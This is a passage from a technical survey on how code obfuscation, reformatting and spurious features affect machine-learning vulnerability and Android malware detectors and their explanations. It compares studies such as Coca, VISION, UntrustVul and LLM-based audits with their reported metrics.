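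The two transformers scored well below 50% on code that was first obfuscated and then reformatted, with CodeT5+ at 37.14%. A detector that had only lost its usual cues would score about 50%, so the rewritten code must have contained cues that pointed to the wrong label.

Imgrund and colleagues combine these results in a measure that they call causal accuracy. They divide the code into C, the part that determines whether it is vulnerable, and A, its incidental appearance. They then estimate the label Y as

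$$P(Y \mid do(C)) \approx \sum_{a} P(Y \mid C, A = a)\,P(a).$$

The notation do(C) means that the estimate keeps C fixed and averages over different appearances, not just the function's original one. In practice, the detector's predictions are averaged over the rewritten versions, using weights P(a) from a language model that are larger for versions that look more like ordinary code. The causal accuracy is the balanced accuracy of these averaged predictions. It was 58.71% for LineVul and 59.09% for CodeT5+, both transformers, and 64.18% for ReVeal. The measure covers only the kinds of appearance the researchers tried, so a detector could do well on it and still depend on something else.

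### Normalising the code first

If formatting misleads a detector, an obvious remedy is to give all code the same formatting before training, which Imgrund and colleagues call normalising. They also tried a stronger version, pre-tokenising, which splits the code into its basic symbols and separates them with single spaces, removing all line breaks and indentation.

| LineVul's training code | Unchanged test code | Reformatted | Uglified | Obfuscated | Causal accuracy |
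|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.09% | 57.67–58.95% | 50.44% | 52.11% | 58.71% |
| Normalised | 83.62% | 67.63–68.68% | 55.77% | 57.29% | 67.46% |
| Pre-tokenised | 65.21% | 65.25% | 60.30% | 60.74% | 65.02% |

Normalising lowered the score on unchanged code by about nine points and raised it on reformatted code by about ten. The pre-tokenised version was the most stable only because it did about equally badly on everything. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that pre-tokenised code looks too different from the ordinary code the model was pretrained on.

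They also tested all three versions on functions from Chromium and Debian that weren't in the training data. The original LineVul, which had the best laboratory result, scored 50%, no better than guessing. The pre-tokenised version scored 55% and the normalised version 64%. LineVul had already failed on reformatted functions from its own dataset, so this result supports using rewritten test code to warn of poor performance on new projects.

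Normalising didn't solve the whole problem. Even though it had trained on a single style, the normalised version still scored about 15 points higher on unchanged test code than on reformatted code. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that other artefacts probably remain. An auditor who runs a formatter over the code before using this detector should expect a score of about 68% rather than 84%.

### Highlighted lines after reformatting

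Imgrund and colleagues also measured how often a detector's highest-ranked line was one of the lines that BigVul marks as flawed. They could do this only for unchanged and reformatted functions, because they had no reliable way to match lines to the original ones after renaming and obfuscation. These results therefore don't show how obfuscation affects a heatmap.

| Test code | Chance | LineVul | CodeT5+ | ReVeal |
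|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 26.86% | 40.33% | 38.67% | 43.09% |
| Chromium style | 26.86% | 37.02% | 44.75% | 44.20% |
| Mozilla style | 25.71% | 38.67% | 40.88% | 43.65% |
| Google style | 28.57% | 38.67% | 44.75% | 44.75% |
| LLVM style | 28.57% | 35.91% | 43.65% | 44.20% |

LineVul beat chance by about 13 points on unchanged code and by about seven on code in LLVM style. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 181 functions, so even in its worst result LineVul missed the flawed line in only eight more functions than on unchanged code. The chance figures are approximate, since Imgrund and colleagues derive them from the average rank a flawed line would have in a random order. The decline in LineVul's highlights is therefore uncertain, although its results fell in all four styles.

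CodeT5+, by contrast, became much less accurate at classifying functions after reformatting, though its highlights improved slightly. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that the model attends to the right code but misclassifies the function.

The same tests also suggest a simpler explanation. The three versions of CodeT5+, trained on original, normalised and pre-tokenised code, had balanced accuracies of 94.62%, 83.15% and 59.51% on unchanged functions, yet all three ranked a flawed line first in exactly 38.67% of cases. Their line scores come from first-layer attention, which apparently changed little in training. The highlights therefore seem to show where the pretrained model tends to focus, regardless of the detector's verdict. If highlights stay the same after a rewrite, that is weak evidence that an explanation is still faithful.

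### Language models on obfuscated code

Li and colleagues tested larger models that write out their findings. They collected 565 vulnerable files in four languages, made twelve obfuscated versions of each, and asked 15 language models to audit them. The models ranged in size from seven billion parameters to 671 billion, the size of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. A detection counted as successful if the model's report included the right type of flaw, even if it also listed several wrong ones.

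Obfuscation hid some flaws and revealed others. Li and colleagues report both as shares of all comparisons between an original file and an obfuscated one, which makes the two effects look fairly balanced, even though obfuscation can only hide a flaw that the model found in the original file. The last two columns of this table adjust for this using the models' average detection rate on the original files.

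| Dataset | Found in original files | Lost, share of all comparisons | Gained, share of all comparisons | Lost, share of flaws found | Gained, share of flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-bugs (Solidity) | 58% | 10.7% | 8.1% | 18% | 19% |
| ReposVul (C++) | 19% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 48% | 8% |
| PrimeVul (C) | 15% | 8.4% | 7.1% | 58% | 8% |
| ReposVul (Python) | 17% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 44% | 8% |

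For Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, the detections lost and gained through obfuscation were balanced. In the other languages, obfuscation made a model miss about half of the flaws it had found and find about one in twelve of those it had missed.

Li and colleagues think obfuscation sometimes helps by removing misleading surface cues. This is plausible, since a reassuring comment or function name could distract a model from a flaw. But a model may also just report more flaws when code looks strange. Qwen2.5-14B reported some kind of flaw in 39% of the original C files and in 80% of them after renaming, but it named the right type in only 8% of cases before renaming and 17% after. Every file in the study was vulnerable, so the results can't show how often the model would report flaws in safe obfuscated code.

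Virtualisation had the strongest effect. On the C files, it lowered DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 17% to 1% and DeepSeek-R1's from 29% to 5%. On Solidity, their success rates fell only from 83% to 80% and from 78% to 74%, respectively.

These figures depend on whether the rewritten files still contained their flaws. GPT-4o, another language model, wrote all the obfuscated versions. Li and colleagues say they checked each one by hand and corrected errors, but they don't report compiling the files or testing whether an exploit still worked. Checking 6,780 files by hand is difficult, especially when a C file of about 250 lines has become bytecode with its own interpreter. If GPT-4o accidentally removed a flaw, a model that stopped reporting it would be right.

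Li and colleagues found that models were more likely to stop detecting a flaw when the rewrite made the code shorter or simpler. They attribute this to the loss of helpful context, but the same thing would happen if GPT-4o had left out part of the program. Compiling the original and rewritten versions of each file and running a known crashing input on both would help separate the two explanations, at least for memory errors.

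The study provides less evidence about explanations than its description suggests. Li and colleagues state that a successful detection requires the right vulnerability type and location. However, their formal scoring rule only checks whether the correct vulnerability is in the model's list, and they define success as identifying its existence and type. A report that named a buffer overflow but pointed to the wrong line could therefore pass.

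They also report that models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning find more flaws in ordinary code but lose more of those detections after obfuscation, at least in the Qwen and Llama families. Part of the larger loss may occur because a model that finds more flaws at first has more detections to lose. It would be fairer to compare losses only among flaws that both kinds of model found before obfuscation.

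Finally, Li and colleagues tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot with GPT-5 and Codex with GPT-5-Codex. The agents usually found more flaws than the other models and rarely lost them, except under virtualisation in C and C++ and embedded assembly code in Solidity. But the test used only 40 files, chosen because the other models' verdicts on them had changed most, which puts those models at a disadvantage. The files were also split into groups of five, so a single file changes a group's result by 20 points. The paper describes the agents both as substantially more robust and as affected almost identically. These results are a reason to test current agents on obfuscated code, but they don't reliably show how well agents handle it.

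### Tracing a verdict back to readable code

A heatmap over virtualised code may be faithful but still useless to a reader. Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*, a study of how well obfuscation hides a programmer's identity. They used 240 C programs, written by 30 programmers who each solved the same eight tasks, and two classifiers that use a program's style to identify who wrote it.

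| Classifier | Original code | Obfuscated, trained on original code | Obfuscated, trained on obfuscated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 68.8% | 3.3% | 24.6% |
| Neural network | 75.4% | 3.3% | 12.1% |

Tigress, the obfuscator in this table, reduced both classifiers' accuracy to chance, which is 3.3% with 30 authors. After training on obfuscated programs, the classifiers again identified some authors. Tigress had therefore disguised the clues to authorship without removing all of them.

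To find these clues, Horlboge and colleagues first highlighted the code that the classifiers relied on. This worked for lightly obfuscated programs, but the highlighted parts of Tigress's output were incomprehensible. They therefore applied occlusion before the obfuscation instead of after it:

1. Divide the original, readable program p into segments.
2. Remove one segment s and obfuscate what remains.
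3. Run the classifier on the result and record its confidence in the true author.
4. Repeat this for every segment.

The score of a segment is the resulting change in confidence,

$$R_s = A(Y(p)) - A(Y(p \setminus s)),$$

where Y is the obfuscator and A is the classifier's confidence in the true author. The heatmap then covers the readable source, although the classifier only ever received obfuscated code.

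Removing single lines gives precise scores but can leave a program that no longer compiles. Horlboge and colleagues therefore also used program slices, which keep the syntax valid but often remove so much code that the clue is hard to locate. Tigress makes random choices, so two runs on the same program can differ. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much of a score comes from the removed segment.

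With these two methods, the researchers traced the clues that Tigress leaves behind to text strings, included libraries and calls to library functions. For example, Tigress hides the text of strings but leaves signs of how many there are and how long they are. Removing such clues reduced the classifiers' accuracy to 7.1% and 5.8%. This confirms that the explanations had found features the classifiers used, which a plausible heatmap alone wouldn't have shown.

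The same procedure could explain a vulnerability detector's verdict on obfuscated code. For `flawed_strdup`, a researcher could remove one line at a time, obfuscate each version and compare the scores. The procedure requires the original source and the obfuscator, so it suits developers who test their own detector. An analyst with only an obfuscated malware sample can't use it.

### Obfuscated Android apps

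Malware analysts often face that situation. *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) tested detectors on 1,303 obfuscated apps and found that most did worse. The drop in performance depended on how much the obfuscation changed the features each detector used. Xmal and RAMDA were more robust because their features stayed largely the same.

In *Light up that Droid!*, Molina-Coronado, Ruggia and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of obfuscation separately for seven groups of features. They applied five kinds of obfuscation with three tools and compared each app before and after. For each group of features, they trained a classifier on unobfuscated apps, then checked whether its verdicts stayed the same after obfuscation. The table shows some of the most instructive cases. Reflection looks up a function by name while the app is running instead of calling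 it directly.

| Features | Obfuscation and tool | Features unchanged | Overlap between verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Encryption, ObfuscAPK | 100% | 100% |
| Text strings | Encryption, DroidChameleon | 1% | 8% |
| API functions | Reflection, DroidChameleon | 41% | 31% |
| API functions | Reflection, AAMO | 49% | 100% |
| File types and sizes | Renaming, ObfuscAPK | 90% | 3% |

The number of changed features is a poor guide to the effect on the verdict. DroidChameleon and AAMO both changed more than half of the API features, but only DroidChameleon changed many verdicts. Renaming changed a tenth of the file features but almost all the verdicts, although the classifier based on these features was already barely better than guessing. A result from a single tool can therefore be misleading about "reflection" or "renaming" in general.

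Encrypting an app's text strings can change the explanation even if the app's behaviour stays the same. If a list of the app's most important features includes several strings, encryption removes them from the app's visible contents, so the list has to change. An analyst who compares the lists from before and after encryption might conclude that the apps are unrelated.

Molina-Coronado and colleagues then built a detector from permissions, API functions and text strings, again training it only on apps without obfuscation. It detected 92.0% of the unobfuscated malware and 88.9% of the obfuscated malware. It wrongly flagged 6.5% of unobfuscated benign apps and 4.4% of obfuscated ones. The lower false alarm rate on obfuscated apps suggests that the detector did not treat obfuscation as a sign of malice, but it could not have learned that association from its training data.

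Other training data could easily provide one. *Understanding Android Obfuscation Techniques* (2018), a large survey of real apps, found that renaming was more common in apps from third-party stores than in malware, while advanced techniques were much more common in malware than in benign apps. Detectors can also pick up such differences, because obfuscation leaves traces that a model can learn. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (2026) lists several machine-learning systems built to recognise it.

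Suppose a training set has equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, and 40% of the malicious apps encrypt their strings but only 10% of the benign ones do. Then 80% of the apps with encrypted strings are malicious. A detector that learns this correlation will tend to flag a harmless app whose developer encrypted its strings to protect them. A faithful explanation would highlight the decryption routine, from which the analyst can tell that the app hides something, but not what.

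Molina-Coronado and colleagues warn that this can happen when researchers use different obfuscation tools or techniques for malicious and benign apps, but they don't measure how often it does. Obfuscating both classes can weaken the association. *DaDiDroid* (2019) presents a detector based on graphs of API calls, which reached 91% accuracy after training only on obfuscated apps. When every app is obfuscated, the presence of obfuscation can't separate malicious from benign apps, although the choice of technique still could.

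## Training detectors to rely less on surface features

Giving all code the same formatting before training removes one surface feature, but names, API calls and other incidental properties remain. Researchers have therefore changed the training itself so that detectors benefit less from using them. Each remedy needs to be tested for both its verdicts and its explanations, because better verdicts don't guarantee better explanations. The tests also need to include transformations that were absent from training, because new code will differ from the training data in unplanned ways.

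### Training on transformed copies

The simplest remedy is to train on code altered by a semantics-preserving transformation, such as renaming every parameter. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tried this with six transformer detectors and 11 transformations, including renaming functions, inserting comments or unexecuted code, and moving a function's body into a second function. They trained each detector on code altered by one transformation, then tested it on code altered by the same transformation or a different one.

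Transforming only the test code lowered accuracy on Devign by 2.5 points on average, and F1 on VulDeePecker's dataset by 4.3 points. Training with the same transformation recovered 69.0% and 66.2% of these losses, but training with a different one increased them by 30.2% and 77.5%, or about 0.8 and 3.3 points. These increases are small in absolute terms, but they suggest that the detectors had adapted to one transformation without learning to ignore surface features in general. Most of the training sets contained only one kind of transformation, so a broader mix might work better.

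### Averaging out misleading names

To find names that mislead a detector, Rahman and colleagues counted how often each variable name and API call appeared in vulnerable and in safe training functions. Then they gave the test functions variable names or API calls typical of the opposite label, placing the calls in blocks that never run. The table shows CodeBERT's F1 scores.

| Change to the test code | Devign | BigVul |
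|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Random variable names | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Variable names typical of the opposite label | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Random unexecuted code | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Unexecuted API calls typical of the opposite label | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Both targeted changes | 0.33 | 0.06 |

Random changes did little damage, so a test that uses only random names can miss a strong dependence on particular ones.

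To weaken this dependence, Rahman and colleagues estimate the label with the names averaged out:

$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_{M} P(Y \mid X = x, M)\,P(M).$$

Here x is the function, Y is its label, and M stands for surface features such as variable and API names. Like the causal accuracy of Imgrund and colleagues, this averages predictions over different appearances of the same function, but here the average becomes the detector's verdict. The method has four steps:

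1. An existing detector turns the function into a vector r.
2. For training, the method picks or constructs another function that has the same label and shares some of the misleading names. The early layers of the network, which mostly capture surface features, turn this second function into a vector m.
3. A small classifier learns to predict the label from r and m together.
4. For a new function, the classifier combines r with the vectors m of 40 random training functions and averages the 40 predictions.

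During training, m contains the predictive information in the names, so the classifier gains less from finding it in r. For a new function, m comes from random functions and contains no information about that function's names.

Suppose the classifier returns 0.9 for `flawed_strdup` if m comes from a function with `flawed` in its name, and 0.3 otherwise. If a tenth of the training functions have this word in their names, the average is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. Renaming the function to `f1` would give the same result if the classifier ignores any trace of the name in r. The method doesn't guarantee this, because r comes from the whole function, including its name. With an alarm threshold of 50%, the detector would now miss the overflow under either name, because removing the shortcut doesn't teach it to recognise the missing byte.

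On unchanged code, the method raised CodeBERT's F1 score on Devign from 0.61 to between 0.63 and 0.66, depending on how it chose the second function. On BigVul the score rose from 0.38 to 0.40 or 0.41. The gains on the altered test code were uneven:

- With misleading variable names, CodeBERT's score rose from 0.52 to at most 0.58 on Devign, and from 0.22 to 0.23 on BigVul.
- With misleading API calls, it rose from 0.52 to at most 0.62 on Devign, and from 0.10 to 0.13 on BigVul.
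- GraphCodeBERT, a related model, got worse in two of the three API settings on Devign, falling from 0.47 to 0.35 and 0.39. In the third it rose to 0.52.

F1 scores can also rise because a detector flags more functions. Nearly half of Devign's functions are labeled vulnerable, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of about 0.63. The same problem affects the tests on new data. Detectors trained on Devign scored 0.10 or 0.11 on BigVul before the causal training and 0.11 to 0.13 after it, still close to the score for flagging every function. For detectors trained on BigVul and tested on Devign, the largest gain was from 0.07 to 0.21. This is the reported 200% improvement, but 0.21 is still far below the 0.63 from flagging every function.

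Rahman and colleagues tested only the kinds of transformation that the training targeted, as Risse and Böhme point out, and didn't test explanations.

### Contrastive training and a stricter explainer

Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) designed *Coca* to improve both the verdicts and the explanations of graph-based detectors. Many explanation methods remove code and rerun the detector, so their highlights can mislead if the detector reacts to irrelevant changes. Coca therefore first trains the detector to react less to such changes.

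It creates variants of each program with six transformations: renaming, swapping the operands of a logical expression, reordering independent statements, exchanging `for` and `while` loops, swapping the branches of an `if`, and replacing `switch` with `if`. A program goes through three of these on average. The network then learns to give two versions of the same program similar vectors, by minimising

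$$-\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j / \tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a / \tau)}.$$

The vectors z_i and z_j belong to the original and its variant, and the sum runs over every program in the batch except the original. A smaller τ makes the loss more sensitive to differences in similarity. This contrastive loss is low when the two versions are closer to each other than to other programs. A second loss of the same form brings together programs with the same label. Coca then freezes the network and trains a classifier on its vectors.

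The first loss should make the vectors of `flawed_strdup` and a renamed copy nearly identical. The second loss can still reward shortcuts, such as one project's error messages or helper calls, which remain after all six transformations.

Cao and colleagues merged five datasets, including Devign and BigVul, into one with 335,671 functions, 29,844 of them vulnerable. Coca's training raised the F1 score of the Devign detector from 32.0% to 35.9%, of ReVeal from 34.6% to 38.1%, and of DeepWukong from 27.2% to 32.3%. Training with only the first loss gave lower scores than ordinary training, at 26.9%, 29.0% and 21.9%. The improvement may therefore come more from grouping programs by label than from the transformed copies. The test functions were not transformed, so the results also don't show whether the detectors resist transformations, including those used in training.

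Coca's explainer looks for the smallest piece of code S that is both sufficient and necessary for the verdict. For a detector that has flagged a function, this amounts to

$$\min |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(S) > 0.5 \ \text{ and } \ f(x \setminus S) < 0.5.$$

In the earlier example of two redundant features, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Only the pair is both sufficient and necessary, so an auditor would learn about both features, whereas GNNExplainer might report just one. However, Coca turns these conditions into penalties and weighs them against the explanation's size, so it can still drop a feature.

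The next table compares three explainers on the ReVeal detector after Coca's training. The test used 10,000 correctly flagged functions from D2A, where the relevant statements are those on the path to the bug.

| Explainer | What it looks for | Highlighted statements that were relevant | Relevant statements that it highlighted | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Sufficient code | 23% | 47% | 17% |
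| CF-GNNExplainer | Necessary code | 39% | 35% | 29% |
| Coca's explainer | Both | 50% | 58% | 45% |

Coca's training also improved the overlap. With ordinary training, the overlap for Coca's explainer was 34%. For P2IM, an older method that deletes code until only a minimal snippet with the same verdict remains, Coca's training raised the overlap from 29% to 36%. Coca is a rare case where researchers measured how a change in training affected explanations and found a clear gain. The gain is in veracity, as judged by D2A's labels, and half of the highlighted statements were still irrelevant.

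In a user study, three students and two security experts rated the explanations of 50 functions. In 86% of cases, they agreed at least somewhat that the explanation contained enough information to understand the flaw. But they had the flaw's description and annotated lines beside each explanation, so the study doesn't show that they could have found the flaw from the explanation alone.

### Pairs with opposite labels

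Coca trains a detector to ignore irrelevant differences between functions. *VISION* pairs each function with a slightly edited version that has the opposite label, so that the detector learns which differences matter. For `flawed_strdup`, the ideal partner would be the same function with `+ 1` added. Both versions have the same name and layout, so a detector can't use those features to tell them apart.

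The researchers took 13,778 functions from PrimeVul's examples of CWE-20, improper input validation. They asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, to add a flaw to each of the 13,349 safe functions and remove the flaw from each of the 429 vulnerable ones. They trained Devign on different mixes of original and edited functions and always tested it on complete pairs. The last column of the table gives the distance between the average explanations for vulnerable and safe functions, multiplied by 10,000.

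| Original / edited functions in training | Accuracy | Pairs with both labels right | Distance between average explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 51.8% | 4.5% | 6.1 |
| 60% / 40% | 97.8% | 93.7% | 1.0 |
| 50% / 50% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 16.0 |
| 0% / 100% | 79.9% | 41.5% | 9.9 |

The pairs contain a new clue that could explain much of the large improvement in verdicts. Almost all the vulnerable functions are GPT-4o-mini's edits, and almost all the safe ones are originals. A detector that used style to identify the edits, and labelled them vulnerable and everything else safe, would be right for 26,698 of the 27,556 functions, or 96.9%, which is only slightly below the best accuracy in the table.

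This doesn't prove that the detector used the clue. The researchers repeated the rarer kinds of example during training, which weakens the link between origin and label. However, a network can memorise a few hundred repeated functions and still use the language model's style for the rest. The two detectors trained on only one source did much worse. That would happen if the other detectors relied on origin, but also if the pairs taught those detectors about flaws. A separate score for the original vulnerable functions and their edited repairs would help to decide between these explanations.

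The published examples contain possible clues of this kind. One edit adds a parameter called `user_input`, and two have comments announcing the new vulnerability. Even if the conversion to a graph drops the comments, the extra parameter remains. The labels can also be uncertain. The edit with the extra parameter passes the number in `user_input` to another function, `net_cmd`, without a check, but whether this is dangerous depends on what `net_cmd` does with it. The researchers acknowledge that the language model may make unrealistic edits, and suggest formal verification as future work.

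The evidence that this training improves explanations is weak. The distance in the last column is largest for the even mix but smallest for the mix with the highest accuracy, and a large distance doesn't mean that the highlights mark the flaw. For one function that the researchers examined in detail, the explanation depended mostly on `EPERM`, a standard error code, when the detector was trained only on original functions. When it was trained on the even mix, the explanation depended more on the array access that the flaw affects. This is encouraging, but a larger test would have to compare highlights with known flaws, as Coca's did. The test edits also came from the same language model as the training edits, so the results don't show how the detector handles repairs by human developers, other kinds of flaw or obfuscated code.

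### Filtering alerts without changing the detector

Tung, Du and colleagues (2025), in *UNTRUSTVUL*, leave the detector as it is and flag alerts whose highlighted lines seem unrelated to any flaw. Their tool takes the function and its heatmap as input. It treats a line as irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

1. The line doesn't resemble known vulnerable lines. Three classifiers vote on this, after training on lines from BigVul that include about 26,000 vulnerable ones.
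2. No path of control or data dependencies leads from the line to one that does resemble them.

The second condition protects lines that look harmless but affect a risky operation, such as a condition that decides whether the program opens a file. The tool then calculates a trust score,

$$\mathcal{T} = \sum_i \frac{s_i + s_{n(i)}}{1 + d_i},$$

where s_i is the attribution score of line i, n(i) is the nearest risky line that it can reach, and d_i is the number of steps to get there. For a risky line, d_i and the second score are both zero. Lines that reach no risky line add nothing.

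In one example, a function opens a file on line 7 without checking whether the path is a link to another file. LineVul correctly flagged the function with almost 100% confidence, but assigned only 8% of the attribution to line 7 and 6% to line 3, a condition that controls whether line 7 runs. The trust score is therefore (0.06 + 0.08)/2 + 0.08 = 0.15. SVulD, another transformer detector, assigned 32% to line 7 and 13% to line 3, for a trust score of about 0.55.

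To test the tool, Tung and colleagues compared the lines highlighted in correct alerts with the lines marked as vulnerable in each dataset. An alert counted as untrustworthy if the overlap was 0.5 or less. The table shows the results on BigVul. AUC is the probability that the tool ranks a random trustworthy alert above a random untrustworthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Untrustworthy alerts | F1, UntrustVul | F1 if it flagged every alert | AUC, UntrustVul |
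|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | 81% | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SVulD | 93% | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| IVDetect | 64% | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| ReVeal | 80% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Flagging every alert would give a higher F1 score than the tool for two of the four detectors, so the AUC is better evidence than the high F1 scores that the tool can separate the two groups. The tool's AUC was also between 0.72 and 0.88 on three other datasets, so it works beyond the project histories it learned from. By comparison, the detector's own confidence had an AUC between 0.31 and 0.60 on BigVul.

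The standard for trustworthiness is strict. A heatmap that highlights the one flawed line and one harmless line has an overlap of exactly 0.5, so it counts as untrustworthy even though it would be useful to an auditor. The test also excludes false alarms, which an auditor would most want to filter out.

More fundamentally, the tool checks the heatmap, not the detector. An unfaithful heatmap can therefore make it reject a correct alarm or accept one based only on the function's name. An alarm based only on the name could pass even with a faithful heatmap, because `flawed_strdup` is on the same line as the parameter `input`, which flows into the call to `malloc`. The tool would probably treat a highlight on that line as relevant.

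### Features missing from the list

Each training method covers only the spurious features its designers anticipated. The causal training of Rahman and colleagues targets variable and API names, and Coca's transformations leave most API calls and error messages unchanged. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies function length as another spurious feature, which neither method targets.

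In PrimeVul's training data, only 0.27% of the shortest functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest. Ranking the test functions by length alone gives an AUC of 0.813, close to CodeBERT's 0.836. But repairs usually add code, such as a missing check, so a detector that relies on length tends to rate the repaired version as more likely to be vulnerable. CodeBERT scored the vulnerable version higher in 41.9% of 564 test pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing.

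Bian and colleagues confirmed the cause using 133 pairs in which the repair had made the function longer. They added unrelated comments to each vulnerable version to make it longer than the repaired version by the same margin. This raised the share of pairs in which CodeBERT scored the vulnerable version higher from 12% to 91%, although the comments don't affect what the code does.

Contrastive training doesn't necessarily solve this problem. SVulD uses it to separate the vectors of vulnerable and repaired functions, but ranked only 38–40% of the test pairs correctly. The training made the two versions different without specifying which should get the higher score. Bian and colleagues' method, CFVul, does specify this, and also averages the prediction over a fixed set of lengths, much as Rahman and colleagues average over names. It ranked 59.4% of the pairs correctly, but its F1 score on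 single functions was lower (0.193 instead of 0.225).

The researchers also tested CFVul on a change that its training didn't include, adding comments to a vulnerable function. This raised CFVul's score in about 74% of cases, compared with 98% for CodeBERT. CFVul's classifier receives length as a separate input, which is held constant, but the vector for the code still reflects the added comments. The researchers didn't test whether CFVul's explanations improved.

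To avoid a hand-written list of names and API calls, Tung and colleagues inserted lines that UntrustVul had judged irrelevant into training functions as unexecuted code, then applied the causal training of Rahman and colleagues. On BigVul, this raised the average overlap between GraphCodeBERT's highlighted lines and the vulnerable ones from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly more than the 0.23 reached with the hand-written list. But UntrustVul's list comes from heatmaps, so it can contain only lines that a heatmap highlights and can't include function length, which isn't a property of any one line.

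## Explanations written by language models or read from their internal features

Better training can change which lines a tool highlights, but its output is still a set of lines. A language model can explain how a flaw works. For the libxml2 overflow, a good rationale would be that `xmlStrncat` gets a negative length from `xmlStrlen` if the string is long enough, and that nothing checks for this before line 26 reserves the memory. This gives the path, the condition and the missing check, which a heatmap can't express. An auditor can compare each part with the code.

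A rationale can be true of the code without explaining why the model flagged the function. The model generates the rationale as it does any other text, so it may not describe the computation behind the verdict. If the verdict comes first, the model writes a rationale to go with it. If the rationale comes first, the verdict can depend on it, but also on anything else in the input, such as the function's name.

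### Correct, complete and faithful explanations

A written explanation is factually correct if its statements about the code are true, and complete if it leaves out nothing relevant to the flaw. Neither property makes it faithful. Suppose a model flags `flawed_strdup` only because of the word `flawed`:

| Reason given for the verdict | Factually correct | Complete | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The function copies `input` into newly reserved memory." | Yes | No | No |
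| "`strcpy` writes one byte more than `malloc` reserved, whatever the input." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The function's name contains the word `flawed`." | Yes | No | Yes |

A developer could fix the bug from the second explanation, but only the third gives the cause of the verdict.

### What reviewers found in structured explanations

In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people check whether a language model's security explanations were factually correct. In their system, VulnLens, the model describes a C or C++ function from seven angles: data flow, memory access, object lifetime, arithmetic, control flow, shared state and external resources. In the prompts, the researchers forbid words such as "vulnerable" and "safe" and tell the model to list missing context instead of guessing. A separate detector then takes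 the code and the seven descriptions as input.

One example is a QEMU function that reads `edid_blob[s->reg]` and then increases `s->reg` (CVE-2019-3812). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified the function as not vulnerable when given only the code. Yet its description of the memory access mentioned that there was no visible check to keep the index within the array, and the patch added this check.

Two reviewers rated all seven descriptions of 30 functions, 210 for each of two models:

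| Rating | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct, first reviewer | 205 (97.6%) | 122 (58.1%) |
| Fully correct, second reviewer | 209 (99.5%) | 138 (65.7%) |
| Partly correct, first and second reviewer | 5 and 1 | 44 and 57 |

The figures for the smaller model are less certain because the reviewers still disagreed on at least 65 of its 210 descriptions after reconsidering their differences. They disagreed on 71 of the 420 ratings overall, and at most six of those were for GPT-5.4.

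The high ratings for GPT-5.4 don't mean that it was right about vulnerabilities 98% of the time, because many of the rated statements are easy to get right, such as that the QEMU function has no branches and opens no files. A description can also be fully correct but fail to mention that a check is missing. The reviewers judged completeness separately and agreed in 84.8% of cases, but Trad and colleagues don't report what share of the descriptions was complete.

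They didn't measure faithfulness either. Since the descriptions contain no verdict, they can't explain one that GPT-5.4 gave. They could still explain the separate detector's verdicts if it relies on them, which the following comparison partly tests:

| Version of the detector | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Code and matching descriptions | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| Code only | 67.9% | 69.9% |
| Trained with descriptions, tested without them | 71.3% | 67.1% |
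| Trained with descriptions of other functions | 62.0% | 66.8% |

Flagging every test function would give an F1 score of about 67%, so accuracy is more informative here. Removing the descriptions lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, so the detector did use them. But accuracy fell by only 0.6 points when the smaller model's descriptions replaced GPT-5.4's, although the reviewers had found fault with more than a third of the replacements. Trad and colleagues suggest that the seven descriptions overlap and that the detector may learn to ignore unsupported details. A correct verdict is therefore little evidence that the description next to it is correct.

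GPT-5.4 also made worse judgements with its own descriptions. It flagged 39.8% of vulnerable functions, down from 45.5%, while its false alarm rate stayed at 8.5%. A model can therefore misjudge code even when it describes the code accurately. The descriptions list missing context, which may have made the model less likely to report a flaw.

### Verdicts on renamed code

If a model's verdict depends on the behaviour that its rationale describes, renaming shouldn't change it. Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, tested 22 language models on the OWASP Benchmark, a Java test suite with more than 2,000 cases. They then renamed the variables, methods and classes and repeated the test. These are some of their results:

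| Model | F1, original names | F1, renamed | Precision and recall, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.75, 0.96 |
| o3-mini | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84, 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.53, 0.99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55, 0.97 |
| Deepcoder (14B) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65, 0.68 |

The losses are small compared with LineVul's collapse on reformatted code, but an unchanged F1 score doesn't always show robustness. About half of the benchmark's cases are vulnerable, so flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.68. GPT-4o-mini was already close to flagging everything, which left renaming little room to lower its score, and GPT-4o came close to doing so after renaming. The result for o3-mini is more convincing because its precision stayed high, although its overall score can stay the same even if individual verdicts changed in opposite directions. Renaming is also a mild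 test. Li and colleagues found much larger losses when obfuscation replaced the program's visible control flow.

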